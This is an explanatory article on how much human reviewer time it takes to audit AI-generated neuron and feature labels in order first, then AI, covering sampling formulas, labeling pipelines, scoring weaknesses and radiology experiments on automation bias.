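# The cost and sampling of independent-first review of AI-generated explanations

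## Why independent-first review runs out of reviewers

An AI-generated explanation is a natural-language statement by an AI system about why or when something happens. An AI system can write thousands or millions of them, for instance one for each component of a neural network, and people who want to rely on them need some idea of how many are wrong. Reviewers tend to agree with an explanation if they read it before studying the evidence, but working out their own answer first takes far longer for each item. The practical problem is deciding how many explanations should get the slower check, which ones, and how much reviewer time to spend on them.

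### A label for a neuron

Language models are neural networks, which are made up of many simple numerical units called neurons. Each neuron's value, called its activation, rises or falls depending on the text the model is processing. A neuron label is a phrase describing the kind of text that makes one neuron active. In 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented labels that GPT-4 had written for every neuron in GPT-2, an older and smaller model. OpenAI called the labels imperfect. Other researchers have since widely adopted and extended the method, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025). Many now label features instead of neurons. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that tends to respond to one recognisable kind of input.

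*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for labeling a neuron or feature and scoring the label. One AI system reads a sample of texts that strongly activate the neuron or feature and writes a label, which is a hypothesis about what those texts have in common. Another system uses the label to predict how active the neuron or feature will be on new text. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

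GPT-4 labeled one neuron "days of the week". In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found that this neuron is active on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but inactive on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. It is also active in an unrelated sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. They measured both kinds of failure on 300 labels drawn at random from about 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. They found that 64% of the test inputs that fitted a label activated its neuron, and that only half of the inputs that activated a neuron fitted its label.

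A poor label can get a high score because the score is based on ten examples, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". Hardly any random sentence contains "2001", so the label will usually get a perfect score even though half of it is false. Human reviewers have to look for errors that this kind of score misses.

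### Two orders of review

In AI-first review, the human reads the AI's explanation and then judges whether it is right. In independent-first review, the human records a hypothesis based on the raw evidence before seeing the AI's explanation.

| Step | AI-first review | Independent-first review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer reads the label "days of the week". | The reviewer sees only the texts, with the neuron's activation marked on each word. |
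| 2 | The reviewer looks at the texts and activations. | The reviewer writes down what seems to make the neuron active. |
| 3 | The reviewer accepts or rejects the label. | The software stores this sealed judgment, which nobody can change afterwards. |
| 4 | | The software shows the AI's label, and the reviewer compares the two. |
| 5 | | If they differ, adjudication settles which is right. |

Disagreements need adjudication because reviewers make mistakes too. For a neuron, the adjudicator can run new sentences through the network, some that mention weekdays and some that don't, and see which hypothesis better predicts the activations.

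The case for the longer procedure rests on two tendencies in human judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability. Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to shift towards a figure or answer they have already seen, and it does not depend on trust in machines. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who introduced the idea in 1974, showed that even an irrelevant number shifts people's estimates towards it. A reviewer might approve the explanation "days of the week" through automation bias, because the software is usually right, or through anchoring, because the phrase has already shaped what they look for in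 the texts.

For numerical judgments researchers can measure the pull. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, set out a standard measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (AI's answer − initial answer)

Weight of advice measures how far a reviewer moves from an initial answer towards the AI's, from 0 for no change to 1 for adopting the AI's answer entirely. If a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight of advice is 0.5. The calculation needs an initial answer, which AI-first review never collects. Sealed initial answers also let an auditor count how often reviewers give up a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI. This happened in about 7% of cases when Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts.

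A wrong label can be hard to spot when it is partly right. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature whose first AI-written label concerned expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, although the feature's main trigger was informal French. The refined labels still mention troubleshooting, so a reviewer who starts from the original label will probably find examples that seem to confirm it. The reviewer would likely notice the French at once by reading the texts first.

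Extra time does not reliably help once the reviewer has seen the answer. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 people spent about 20 minutes per question researching an AI's answers online and became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones. Experiments on the order of judgment address the separate question of how much a sealed first answer improves the final judgment.

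### What the slower order costs

Suppose a batch has 10,000 explanations, and AI-first review takes 2 minutes per explanation while independent-first review takes 20. These numbers are illustrative, and the actual time needed to check a neuron label may differ.

AI-first review of the whole batch takes 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours. Independent-first review takes about 3,333 hours, or roughly two years of one person's time at 1,600 working hours a year. A team with 100 hours can complete 3,000 AI-first reviews but only 300 independent-first reviews, a sampling fraction of 3%.

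Two years of work could be feasible for an important batch, since ten reviewers could finish it in a few months. But reviewing time grows in proportion to the number of explanations. OpenAI's method produced labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL alone, and at 20 minutes each, a single reviewer would need more than 60 years to review them. Barez and colleagues write about automated analysis reaching millions of features in the most advanced models, and one million would take a single reviewer about 208 years.

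### Three purposes of checking

How far 300 reviews go depends on what the team wants from them.

A review team may want to estimate the error rate, the share of explanations in a batch that are wrong by a stated standard. If 15 of 300 randomly chosen explanations are wrong, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. In a batch of 10,000, that interval corresponds to about 300 to 800 wrong explanations, which is precise enough for many decisions.

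The aim of a review may only be to detect that something is wrong. Veterinary authorities face this problem when they want to show that a herd or a country is free of an infection. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains that they choose a low level of infection and calculate how likely their tests would be to miss an infection at that level, rather than trying to measure how common the infection is. For a batch of explanations, the corresponding level is the tolerable error rate, the highest error rate at which the batch may still be relied on for its purpose.

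Factories use a related practice called acceptance sampling, in which an inspector tests a random sample and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the result. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, by the US standards agency NIST, traces the method's early use to bullet testing in the Second World War, when testing every bullet would have left none to ship. NIST stresses that the aim is to decide whether to accept the batch, not to estimate its quality.

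The team may instead want to correct individual explanations, because someone will act on each of them. Sampling does very little for this goal. If 500 of the 10,000 explanations are wrong, 300 random reviews will find about 15 of the errors. Correcting those leaves about 485, so the error rate falls only from 5% to about 4.85%. An industrial sampling standard from the standards body ASTM states that the quality of the uninspected articles remains unknown, and that any buyer who relies on sampling must be willing to accept some defective ones. A sample with too many errors can still lead to corrections indirectly, if the team rejects the batch and generates new explanations with a better method.

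### How many checks it takes to find an error

The number of checks needed for detection follows from a short calculation. Let p be the share of explanations that are wrong, and suppose for now that a reviewer recognises every wrong explanation. One randomly chosen explanation is correct with probability 1 − p. All n explanations in a random sample are correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the sample contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To make that probability at least C, the reviewer needs

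(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sufficient sample:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

| Share of explanations that are wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Hours at 20 minutes each | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 20 | 90 |
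| 1% | 299 | 100 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 998 | 4,603 |

The budget of 100 hours is therefore just enough to detect a 1% error rate with 95% probability. The same arithmetic applies to tests that try to provoke harmful output from AI models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also arrives at 299 trials for a harm rate of 1%. Each tenfold drop in the error rate requires about ten times as many checks, so the budget is too small to reliably detect errors much rarer than 1%.

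The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the batch. The formula treats each check as an independent draw, but a reviewer sampling from a real batch does not pick the same item twice. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* gives the exact expression for that case, the hypergeometric distribution. If d explanations out of N are wrong, the probability that a sample of n contains none of them is the number of ways to choose n items from the N − d correct ones, divided by the number of ways to choose n items from all N. With a 1% error rate and a target of 95%, the exact answer is 258 checks for a batch of 1,000, 294 for 10,000 and 299 for a million. The simple formula noticeably overstates the number of checks needed only when the sample is a large part of the batch.

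Reviewers miss some errors. If a reviewer recognises a wrong explanation with probability s, each check reveals an error with probability s × p, which replaces p in the formula. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors needs 373 checks at a 1% error rate, or about 124 hours.

This adjustment favours AI-first review only if its reviewers catch enough of the errors, and a team cannot know whether they do without some independent judgments to compare against. Suppose that a reviewer who has read the AI's label catches only half of the errors. Detection at a 1% error rate then takes 598 checks, or about 20 hours at 2 minutes each. With these illustrative times, AI-first review detects errors in less time unless its catch rate is less than about a tenth of that of independent-first review. But the misses are unlikely to fall evenly. For an error like the troubleshooting label on the French feature,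 the catch rate may be close to zero, and then thousands of quick reviews would turn up nothing. An unknown catch rate also makes estimates of the error rate unreliable. A reviewer who misses half of the errors will report a 5% error rate as 2.5%.

How the team draws the sample also matters, because Barez and colleagues warn that an AI system that writes explanations can repeat one systematic error across everything it analyses. If the team selects explanations at random from a fixed batch, each draw still has probability p of being wrong, whatever caused the errors. Selecting a block of 300 neighbouring neurons does not guarantee this. A good result for one batch also does not necessarily apply to the next, particularly if a different model wrote the next one.

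### What a clean sample shows

Suppose that the 300 reviews find no errors at all. The calculation now runs in the other direction, from the sample to the highest error rate that remains plausible. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Doctors use this rule for complications they have not yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who reported series of operations without a death. They gave it as the upper 95% confidence limit for samples of more than 30. For 300 reviews that find no errors, the limit is 1%, or about 100 wrong explanations in the batch of 10,000.

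The limit means that if the error rate were 1% or more, a clean run of 300 would happen at most about 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of lying below 1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the exact version of the limit for audits of software that detects AI-written text, makes this distinction and adds that the auditor must fix the sample size in advance. A reviewer who keeps going until the results look good enough needs a different method. A clean sample also provides only weak evidence for one low rate over another. Kaur calculates that it takes 458 clean trials to shift the odds between rates of 1% and 0.5% tenfold.

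Finding one error in a sample does not show that the error rate is too high. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross-border pathogens*, a European guide to disease surveillance, points out that a single positive test does not show that an infection has passed the chosen threshold. If 0.5% of the explanations are wrong, well below a tolerable rate of 1%, a random sample of 300 will contain at least one error about 78% of the time. A team that rejected every batch with an error in its sample would therefore reject most batches of that quality. To avoid this, auditors' sample-size rules permit a few errors if the sample is larger.

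These results all concern the batch as a whole. Suppose one particular explanation among the 10,000 is wrong and someone will base an important decision on it. A random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. To raise that chance to 95%, the team would have to review 9,500 explanations, which would take about 3,167 of the 3,333 hours needed to review them all.

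## AI-written labels for neurons and features, and what it costs to check one

Researchers have automated every stage of labeling neurons and features, from gathering the evidence to scoring the result. An AI-written label now costs a few cents at most, and often far less than one cent. A person needs several minutes to work out a label without the AI's help.

### The labeling pipeline

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source pipeline that follows the usual procedure of writing a label for each feature and testing the label's predictions. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal activity into parts, only a few of which are active at a time. The pipeline runs 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model and records where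 each feature is active. For each feature, a language model reads 40 excerpts that activate it, each 32 tokens long with the active tokens marked, and writes a label.

To produce its 2023 neuron labels, OpenAI ran 50,000 pieces of text through GPT-2 and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). To score a label, OpenAI then had GPT-4 predict the activation level of every token. Paulo and colleagues mostly use simpler yes-or-no tests. In detection, a language model judges whether an excerpt activates the feature at all. In fuzzing, some of the excerpt's tokens are marked, and the language model judges whether the marks are in the right places.

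The label depends on which excerpts the language model reads. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the strongest activations are specific but miss many weaker cases, while labels written from a sample of the whole range can be too broad. In one autoencoder with about 131,000 features, 15% never activated on the 10 million tokens examined, so there was no evidence for labeling them. A human reviewer who works from the same excerpts faces the same limits.

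### Scale and price

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its 2023 labels, which covered 307,200 neurons, scored poorly.

In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It put the cost of earlier methods at about $200,000. Most of the saving came from simpler scoring. Scoring by predicting the activation of every token in five excerpts took about 24,000 input tokens per feature, while scoring by yes-or-no judgments took fewer than 800.

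Later that year, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) labeled 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $21,000, or 4.6 cents each. Each label cost more partly because the system wrote 25 candidates per neuron and kept the one with the best score.

Paulo and colleagues estimated in 2025 that writing one million labels would cost $200. Scoring each label on 100 excerpts with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would cost about $5,900 by detection or $6,800 by fuzzing. Checking the labels therefore costs about 30 times as much as writing them, even with no human involved.

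Work in 2026 still relies on this approach. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated hundreds of sparse autoencoders, with between 4,000 and 128,000 features each, and describes the explain-then-predict procedure as standard. Neuronpedia, a public website of labeled features, also has a cheaper experimental method. According to the forum post *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature*, this method feeds a feature directly into a model trained to describe internal activity. The resulting label isn't based on example texts, so a reviewer would have to collect the evidence separately.

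### What a good score can hide

Huang and colleagues' tests of high-scoring labels cast doubt on whether automatic scores reliably separate right labels from wrong ones, which makes human review more important. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) identifies a further problem in how pipelines construct their test excerpts.

Chen studied fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia for 500 random GPT-2 features. The excerpts that activated a feature were 17 tokens long, and the strongest activation nearly always fell on the ninth token. In the other excerpts, that token was almost never marked. Chen therefore tried a rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked. Chen measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on active and inactive excerpts. The rule scored 0.979, while the language models that read the labels averaged 0.838.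 Guessing gives 0.5.

Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code. The rule still scored 0.880 when Chen instead assumed that the marks in inactive excerpts were placed at random. There is little sign that the language models exploited this rule, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. But a score of 0.84 is hard to interpret if a rule that ignores the label can score higher.

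A useful control is to repeat the test with labels that belong to other features. On excerpts cut at random positions, the scoring model that Chen tested achieved a correlation of 0.331 using the real labels and 0.013 using shuffled ones. The real labels clearly carried some information, but this does not show that any particular label was right.

Paulo and colleagues also compared automatic scores with human ratings. People rated 81 labels against 700 excerpts on a four-point scale, from "not related to the text" to a full description of the activations. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing scores and 0.59 for detection scores. The raters saw the AI's label from the start (AI-first review), so anchoring may have affected the ratings used as the benchmark.

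An average score can also hide problems in the features that matter most. Zhang and Wang found that the features contributing most to a model's activity were less interpretable than the rest. An autoencoder's ten most frequently active features typically accounted for about 8% of the activity on a given input. A random sample of 300 features from 100,000 would probably include none of those ten.

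### People who worked without the AI's answer

In 2023, OpenAI had contractors write explanations of neurons as a human baseline. It concluded that GPT-4's explanations were worse than the human ones.

Choi and colleagues got a different result a year later. An expert annotator described 100 randomly chosen neurons, using the same excerpts as the AI but without seeing its labels. The work took 6 hours, or about 3.6 minutes per neuron. The human descriptions scored 0.55 on average and the AI's labels scored 0.61. The AI's label scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

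The comparison's setup somewhat favoured the AI. The AI system could choose from 25 candidate labels per neuron, while the annotator wrote about three. The scoring model had also been trained on AI-written labels. With a scoring model without this training, the average scores were 0.34 for the annotator and 0.38 for the AI.

The 3.6-minute figure is a rare measurement of how long it takes to form an independent hypothesis, but other reviewers may be slower. The annotator was one of the researchers, and the team chose this person because their descriptions consistently scored higher than those of three other experts. But the annotator spent some of the time revising descriptions to improve their scores, which a reviewer would not need to do.

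A more thorough inspection would take longer. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) divided each feature's activations into 11 intervals from weak to strong. One author, working blind, scored 412 intervals across 162 features and neurons. The team examined the whole range because many neurons that respond to several unrelated things seem to have a single meaning when judged only by their strongest activations. They described the work as labor intensive.

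The instructions told the annotator to first form an interpretation from the evidence. The annotator then rated their confidence in it, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the feature's effects on the model's output. This resembles the start of independent-first review, but the instructions did not ask the annotator to write the interpretation down, and the exercise included no comparison with an AI's label.

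Out of a maximum of 14, the median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant the annotator could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. Independent-first review therefore needs to allow "no hypothesis" as an answer. The reviewer may have missed a pattern, or there may be no simple pattern. If there is none, a confident AI label is wrong, so the review team should not discard these items.

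### When two hypotheses match

If reviewers chose answers from a fixed list, software could compare their answers with the AI's. Free-text hypotheses are harder to compare because similar wording doesn't reliably show whether two hypotheses describe the same pattern, and neither does different wording.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) shows labels that GPT-4 wrote for the same neuron in response to different prompts. One was "phrases implying successful achievement or performance" and another was "phrases that indicate an evaluation or judgement". They received similar ratings, 4.6 and 4.8, but a phrase about a terrible performance fits only the second. Another neuron received the similar labels "words ending in 'amy'" and "the partial word 'amy', regardless of the context", but only the second covers "amygdala".

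The simplest matching rule is to have a person compare the two hypotheses using a written scale. Paulo and colleagues' scale has separate levels for vague and incomplete explanations, and a review team could adapt it to record partial matches. The comparison is quick, but it depends on the person's judgment of how much a difference matters.

Software can instead measure the similarity of the two texts, but the scores can be badly misleading. *Quantitative Evaluations*, which reports tests of a method for labeling neurons in image models, describes a comparison between AI-written labels and human annotations. Giving every neuron the label "depictions" scored higher than any of the real methods.

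A third option is to compare what the hypotheses predict. EleutherAI treats an explanation as a classifier, meaning a rule that sorts texts into those that activate the feature and those that do not. It gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that the AI's label is "the word 'stop'", that the reviewer writes "'stop' after 'don't'", and that the team tests both on 100 texts:

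| Text contains | Number of texts | Feature active | AI's prediction | Reviewer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "don't stop" | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "won't stop" | 20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| "bus stop" | 20 | No | Yes | No |
| No "stop" | 40 | No | No | No |

The two hypotheses give the same prediction for only 60 of the 100 texts, so the team would treat them as different. Both are wrong, because the AI's label covers all 40 active texts but also 20 inactive ones, while the reviewer's hypothesis covers only half of the active texts. The AI's label has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.83 against 0.75. If the adjudicator picked the hypothesis with the higher score, the team would record a label that is too broad as correct. Besides comparing the hypotheses, the team needs to decide in advance how accurate a label has to be.

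The result also depends on the test texts. In a random sample of web text, few passages would contain "stop", so the two hypotheses would make the same prediction for nearly every passage. The test needs near misses such as "bus stop", which EleutherAI suggests finding among texts that activate similar features.

Sometimes two hypotheses differ because one describes what activates a feature and the other describes the feature's effect. EleutherAI describes a feature that is active on assorted function words and punctuation marks, with no obvious pattern, but makes the model more likely to write "she" or "her" next. A reviewer could describe the activating text while the AI describes the effect, and both could be right. Huang and colleagues test these two kinds of claim separately, by observing when a neuron is active and by intervening on it. Reviewers should therefore know which kind of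 claim the AI's label is before they write their own label.

### Who is wrong when they disagree

The mistake will often be the reviewer's. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) notes that crowd workers make frequent errors when they rate neuron descriptions, and even Choi and colleagues' expert scored lower than the AI on most neurons.

Suppose that the AI is wrong on 5% of items and the reviewer on 15%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, and that two wrong hypotheses never match each other. The expected disagreements are then:

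| Who is wrong | Share of all items | Expected number in 300 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reviewer | 0.15 × 0.95 = 14.25% | 43 |
| Only the AI | 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25% | 13 |
| Both, in different ways | 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75% | 2 |
| Total | 19.25% | 58 |

The AI's label is right in about three quarters of the disagreements, so a team that counted every disagreement as an AI error would report an error rate of 19% instead of 5%. The reviewer's sealed hypothesis is useful mainly for identifying the 58 items that need a closer look.

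It might seem possible to avoid adjudication by correcting for the reviewer's errors. If a is the AI's error rate, r is the reviewer's and D is the share of disagreements, the same assumptions give

D = a + r − a × r

and therefore

a = (D − r) / (1 − r)

With D at 19.25% and r at 15%, the formula correctly gives an AI error rate of 5%. But the result is very sensitive to r. Assuming an r of 10% gives an AI error rate of about 10%, while assuming 18% gives 1.5%. Few teams will know their reviewers' error rate that precisely without adjudicating a good number of cases. The formula also gives only an overall rate and does not identify which labels are wrong.

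During adjudication, it would be sensible to hide which hypothesis came from the AI, since automation bias could affect the adjudicator too.

The reviewer's errors may not be independent of the AI's. If both see only the strongest activations, they can both miss a neuron's other meanings and agree on a wrong label. Suppose this happens on 6 of the 300 items. A team that adjudicates only disagreements would find 9 of the AI's 15 errors and report an error rate of 3% instead of 5%. Reviewers can reduce this risk by looking at excerpts from the whole activation range. The team can also adjudicate a random sample of the agreements. A sample of 30 would have about an even chance of including at least one of the 6 shared errors.

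### The cost of one review

The table below estimates the cost of independent-first review step by step, using the time Choi and colleagues measured. The comparison and adjudication times and the 19% disagreement rate are assumptions.

| Step | Time | Hours for 300 items |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the evidence and write a hypothesis | 3.6 minutes per item | 18 |
| Seal the hypothesis | A few seconds per item | Under 1 |
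| Compare it with the AI's label | 1 minute per item | 5 |
| Adjudicate | 15 minutes for each of 58 disagreements | 14.5 |

The total is about 37.5 hours, or 7.5 minutes per item. Adjudication takes almost 40% of the time even though fewer than a fifth of the items need it. A team that planned only for the writing would need about twice the time it expected.

In 100 hours, reviewers can complete about 800 reviews at 7.5 minutes each, instead of the 300 calculated earlier. If about 0.4% of labels are wrong and reviewers catch every wrong label they see, 800 reviews have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The earlier assumption of 20 minutes is still reasonable for a more careful review. If inspecting the full range of activations takes 15 minutes, the average review takes about 19 minutes, and 300 reviews take nearly 95 hours.

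Even by the faster estimate, checking a label costs far more than writing one. If a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, 300 reviews cost about $2,250, more than ten times Paulo and colleagues' estimate for writing a million labels.

If the AI's labels were more accurate, each error would take longer to find. With an AI error rate of 5%, the team finds about 15 errors in the 37.5 hours, or one every 2.5 hours. If the AI's error rate fell to 1% and the reviewer's stayed at 15%, 300 reviews would still produce about 48 disagreements to adjudicate. Only about 3 of them would involve an AI error, so the team would spend nearly 12 hours for each one it found.

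## Experiments on judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

Independent-first review is worth the extra time only if the team learns something from it that they would not learn from AI-first review. The most direct evidence comes from radiology, where researchers can show a reader an answer they know to be wrong and record what the reader does. Reading a mammogram is very different from reviewing a neuron label, but in both tasks a person interprets evidence while an AI's interpretation is available.

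### Reading with a wrong suggestion in view

Radiologists grade mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, where higher categories generally mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. The system suggested the wrong category for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the radiologists' accuracy by experience. The last column of the table below applies the detection formula from the first section to these figures.

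| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of detecting a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 1,512 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 1,207 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 657 |

The number of checks is based on the assumption that label reviewers catch errors as often as these radiologists chose the right category after seeing a wrong suggestion. This assumption is somewhat pessimistic, because a radiologist could reject the suggestion and still choose another wrong category. At 2 minutes each, 1,512 AI-first reviews take about 50 hours. Independent-first reviewers who catch 80% of errors need 373 reviews, which take about 47 hours at the 7.5 minutes each estimated in the previous section. AI-first review might therefore save no time when the reviewers are inexperienced.

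Dratsch and colleagues compared accuracy on different mammograms. Adnan Taib and colleagues compared radiologists' readings of the same 60 mammograms with and without AI advice, according to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, radiologists found 71% of the cancers when working alone and 39% when using the AI. Their eyes also settled on fewer points per second when they used the AI.

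The AI's false alarms did less damage than its omissions. When the AI flagged something harmless, radiologists with AI assistance correctly dismissed the finding more often than those working alone (39% against 21%). Many wrong neuron labels are omissions. For example, a label about troubleshooting gives a reviewer no reason to look for informal French.

The AI is wrong far more often in these experiments than in ordinary practice, where AI support can improve results, as it did in a large Swedish trial of breast screening. But the cases that matter for an audit are those where the AI is wrong.

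### The same wrong advice after a first read

Asking radiologists to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's might reduce the harm from wrong suggestions. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study in *European Radiology*. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them alone, then with AI recommendations, and then with recommendations and heatmaps, which are coloured overlays showing the parts of an image that most influenced the AI.

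The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, making them wrong but still plausible. Six radiologists each read the 60 mammograms with altered recommendations, for a total of 360 readings. In half of these readings, the radiologist saw the recommendation first, and in the other half only after making an initial read.

| | Recommendation shown first | Recommendation shown after the first read |
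|---|---|---|
| What the researchers counted | The radiologist followed the wrong recommendation | The radiologist changed a correct answer towards the wrong recommendation |
| Recommendation only | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) |
| Recommendation and heatmap | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The first read hardly reduced the influence of the wrong advice, although the two columns measure slightly different things. The 65 cases probably include some mistakes that the AI did not cause, because a radiologist who saw the recommendation first might have chosen that wrong category anyway. In each of the 61 cases, the radiologist had given the right answer before seeing the recommendation. Radiologists abandoned at least 33.9% of their correct first answers, and probably more, because the 180 readings in that column also include any in which the first answer was wrong.

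The sample is also too small to rule out a useful benefit from reading first. If all the readings were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between 36.1% and 33.9% would run from about 8 points in favour of seeing the AI first to 12 points in favour of reading first. The true uncertainty is larger because the same six people made all the readings. The two least experienced radiologists deferred to the AI more often than the two most experienced, by about 10 points in either order, but two readers per group are too few to show much about the effect of experience in general.

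All the readings took place at one centre, the AI had an error rate of 30%, and half of the mammograms showed cancer, far more than in routine screening. The study therefore cannot show how often radiologists give up correct answers in practice, only that they can do so often, even after recording their own answer.

Other experiments found that judging first helped more, or that people revised their judgments much less. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested both orders with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians, who judged photographs of skin conditions. Everyone made two decisions per image, so both orders involved the same number of decisions. In both groups, seeing the AI's suggestion first led to worse results when the suggestion was wrong.

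In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers immediately, and eight entered their own first. Those eight later changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, equivalent to about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's.

A rate of 5% is far below Pesapane's 34%, but it covers every disagreement, including those where the AI was right. The tasks also differed. Moving one step along a scale is a smaller concession than reversing a yes-or-no answer, and Pesapane and colleagues chose errors that would look plausible.

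The veterinary radiologists were also sometimes wrong to stick to their own answers. The AI was right on 94% of findings and the radiologists who answered first were right on 90%, and their final answers differed from the AI's in 11% of cases. Each answer was yes or no, so exactly one side was right in each disagreement, and these figures imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of them. Answering first can leave people too attached to their own mistakes or too ready to give up correct answers.

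### Which answer an audit should count

A team that collects both answers should score the one sealed before the reviewer saw the AI's label, because the label cannot have influenced it. The revised answer has little protection from that influence.

The difference matters in the earlier example of 300 reviews, where the reviewer's hypothesis was right in 13 of the 15 cases in which the AI's label was wrong. If reviewers gave up a third of those 13 hypotheses after seeing the label, about 4 AI errors would no longer appear as disagreements. The team would find 11 errors instead of 15 and report an error rate of 3.7% instead of 5%. The team could not detect this loss from the revised answers alone, because they do not show who changed their mind.

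Using the revised answers would save some adjudication. If reviewers also withdrew half of the 43 hypotheses on which only they were wrong, the team would have about 21 fewer cases to adjudicate, saving around 5 hours at 15 minutes each. But reviewers would then be settling disagreements by themselves with the AI's label in front of them, which independent-first review is meant to prevent.

The revised answer can still be the better one to act on. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainee radiologists graded mammograms alone and then reconsidered their grades four weeks later with an AI's output. They changed 9.7% of their 2,230 grades, and the share of suspicious cases they recognised, judged against two experts' consensus, rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. No group reconsidered its grades without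 the AI, so the second look may account for part of the gain. A doctor deciding on a biopsy and a team publishing corrected labels both want the best final answer, but an auditor estimating how often the AI is wrong needs an answer that the AI did not influence.

It therefore makes sense to store both answers and the reason for any change. Cîrlig and colleagues asked the trainees whether they had changed their answer because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, because they trusted it over their own judgment, or for another reason. If reviewers of neuron labels often gave the second reason, that would suggest they were deferring to the AI without finding new evidence.

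The team should also send every sealed disagreement to adjudication rather than let reviewers choose which ones need it. Fogliato and colleagues let their radiologists request a colleague's opinion. When radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw the AI's answers from the start requested a second opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% for those who had answered first. These rates varied a lot between individuals, but they suggest that people who have committed to an answer may see less need to check it.

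### Minutes and accuracy in the two orders

Fogliato and colleagues also timed the work. The accuracy figures in the last two rows cover only the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least, because the correct answers were most reliable for those findings.

| | AI's answers shown immediately | AI's answers shown after a first read |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per X-ray | 139 seconds | 152 seconds |
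| Average time per X-ray | 191 seconds | 189 seconds |
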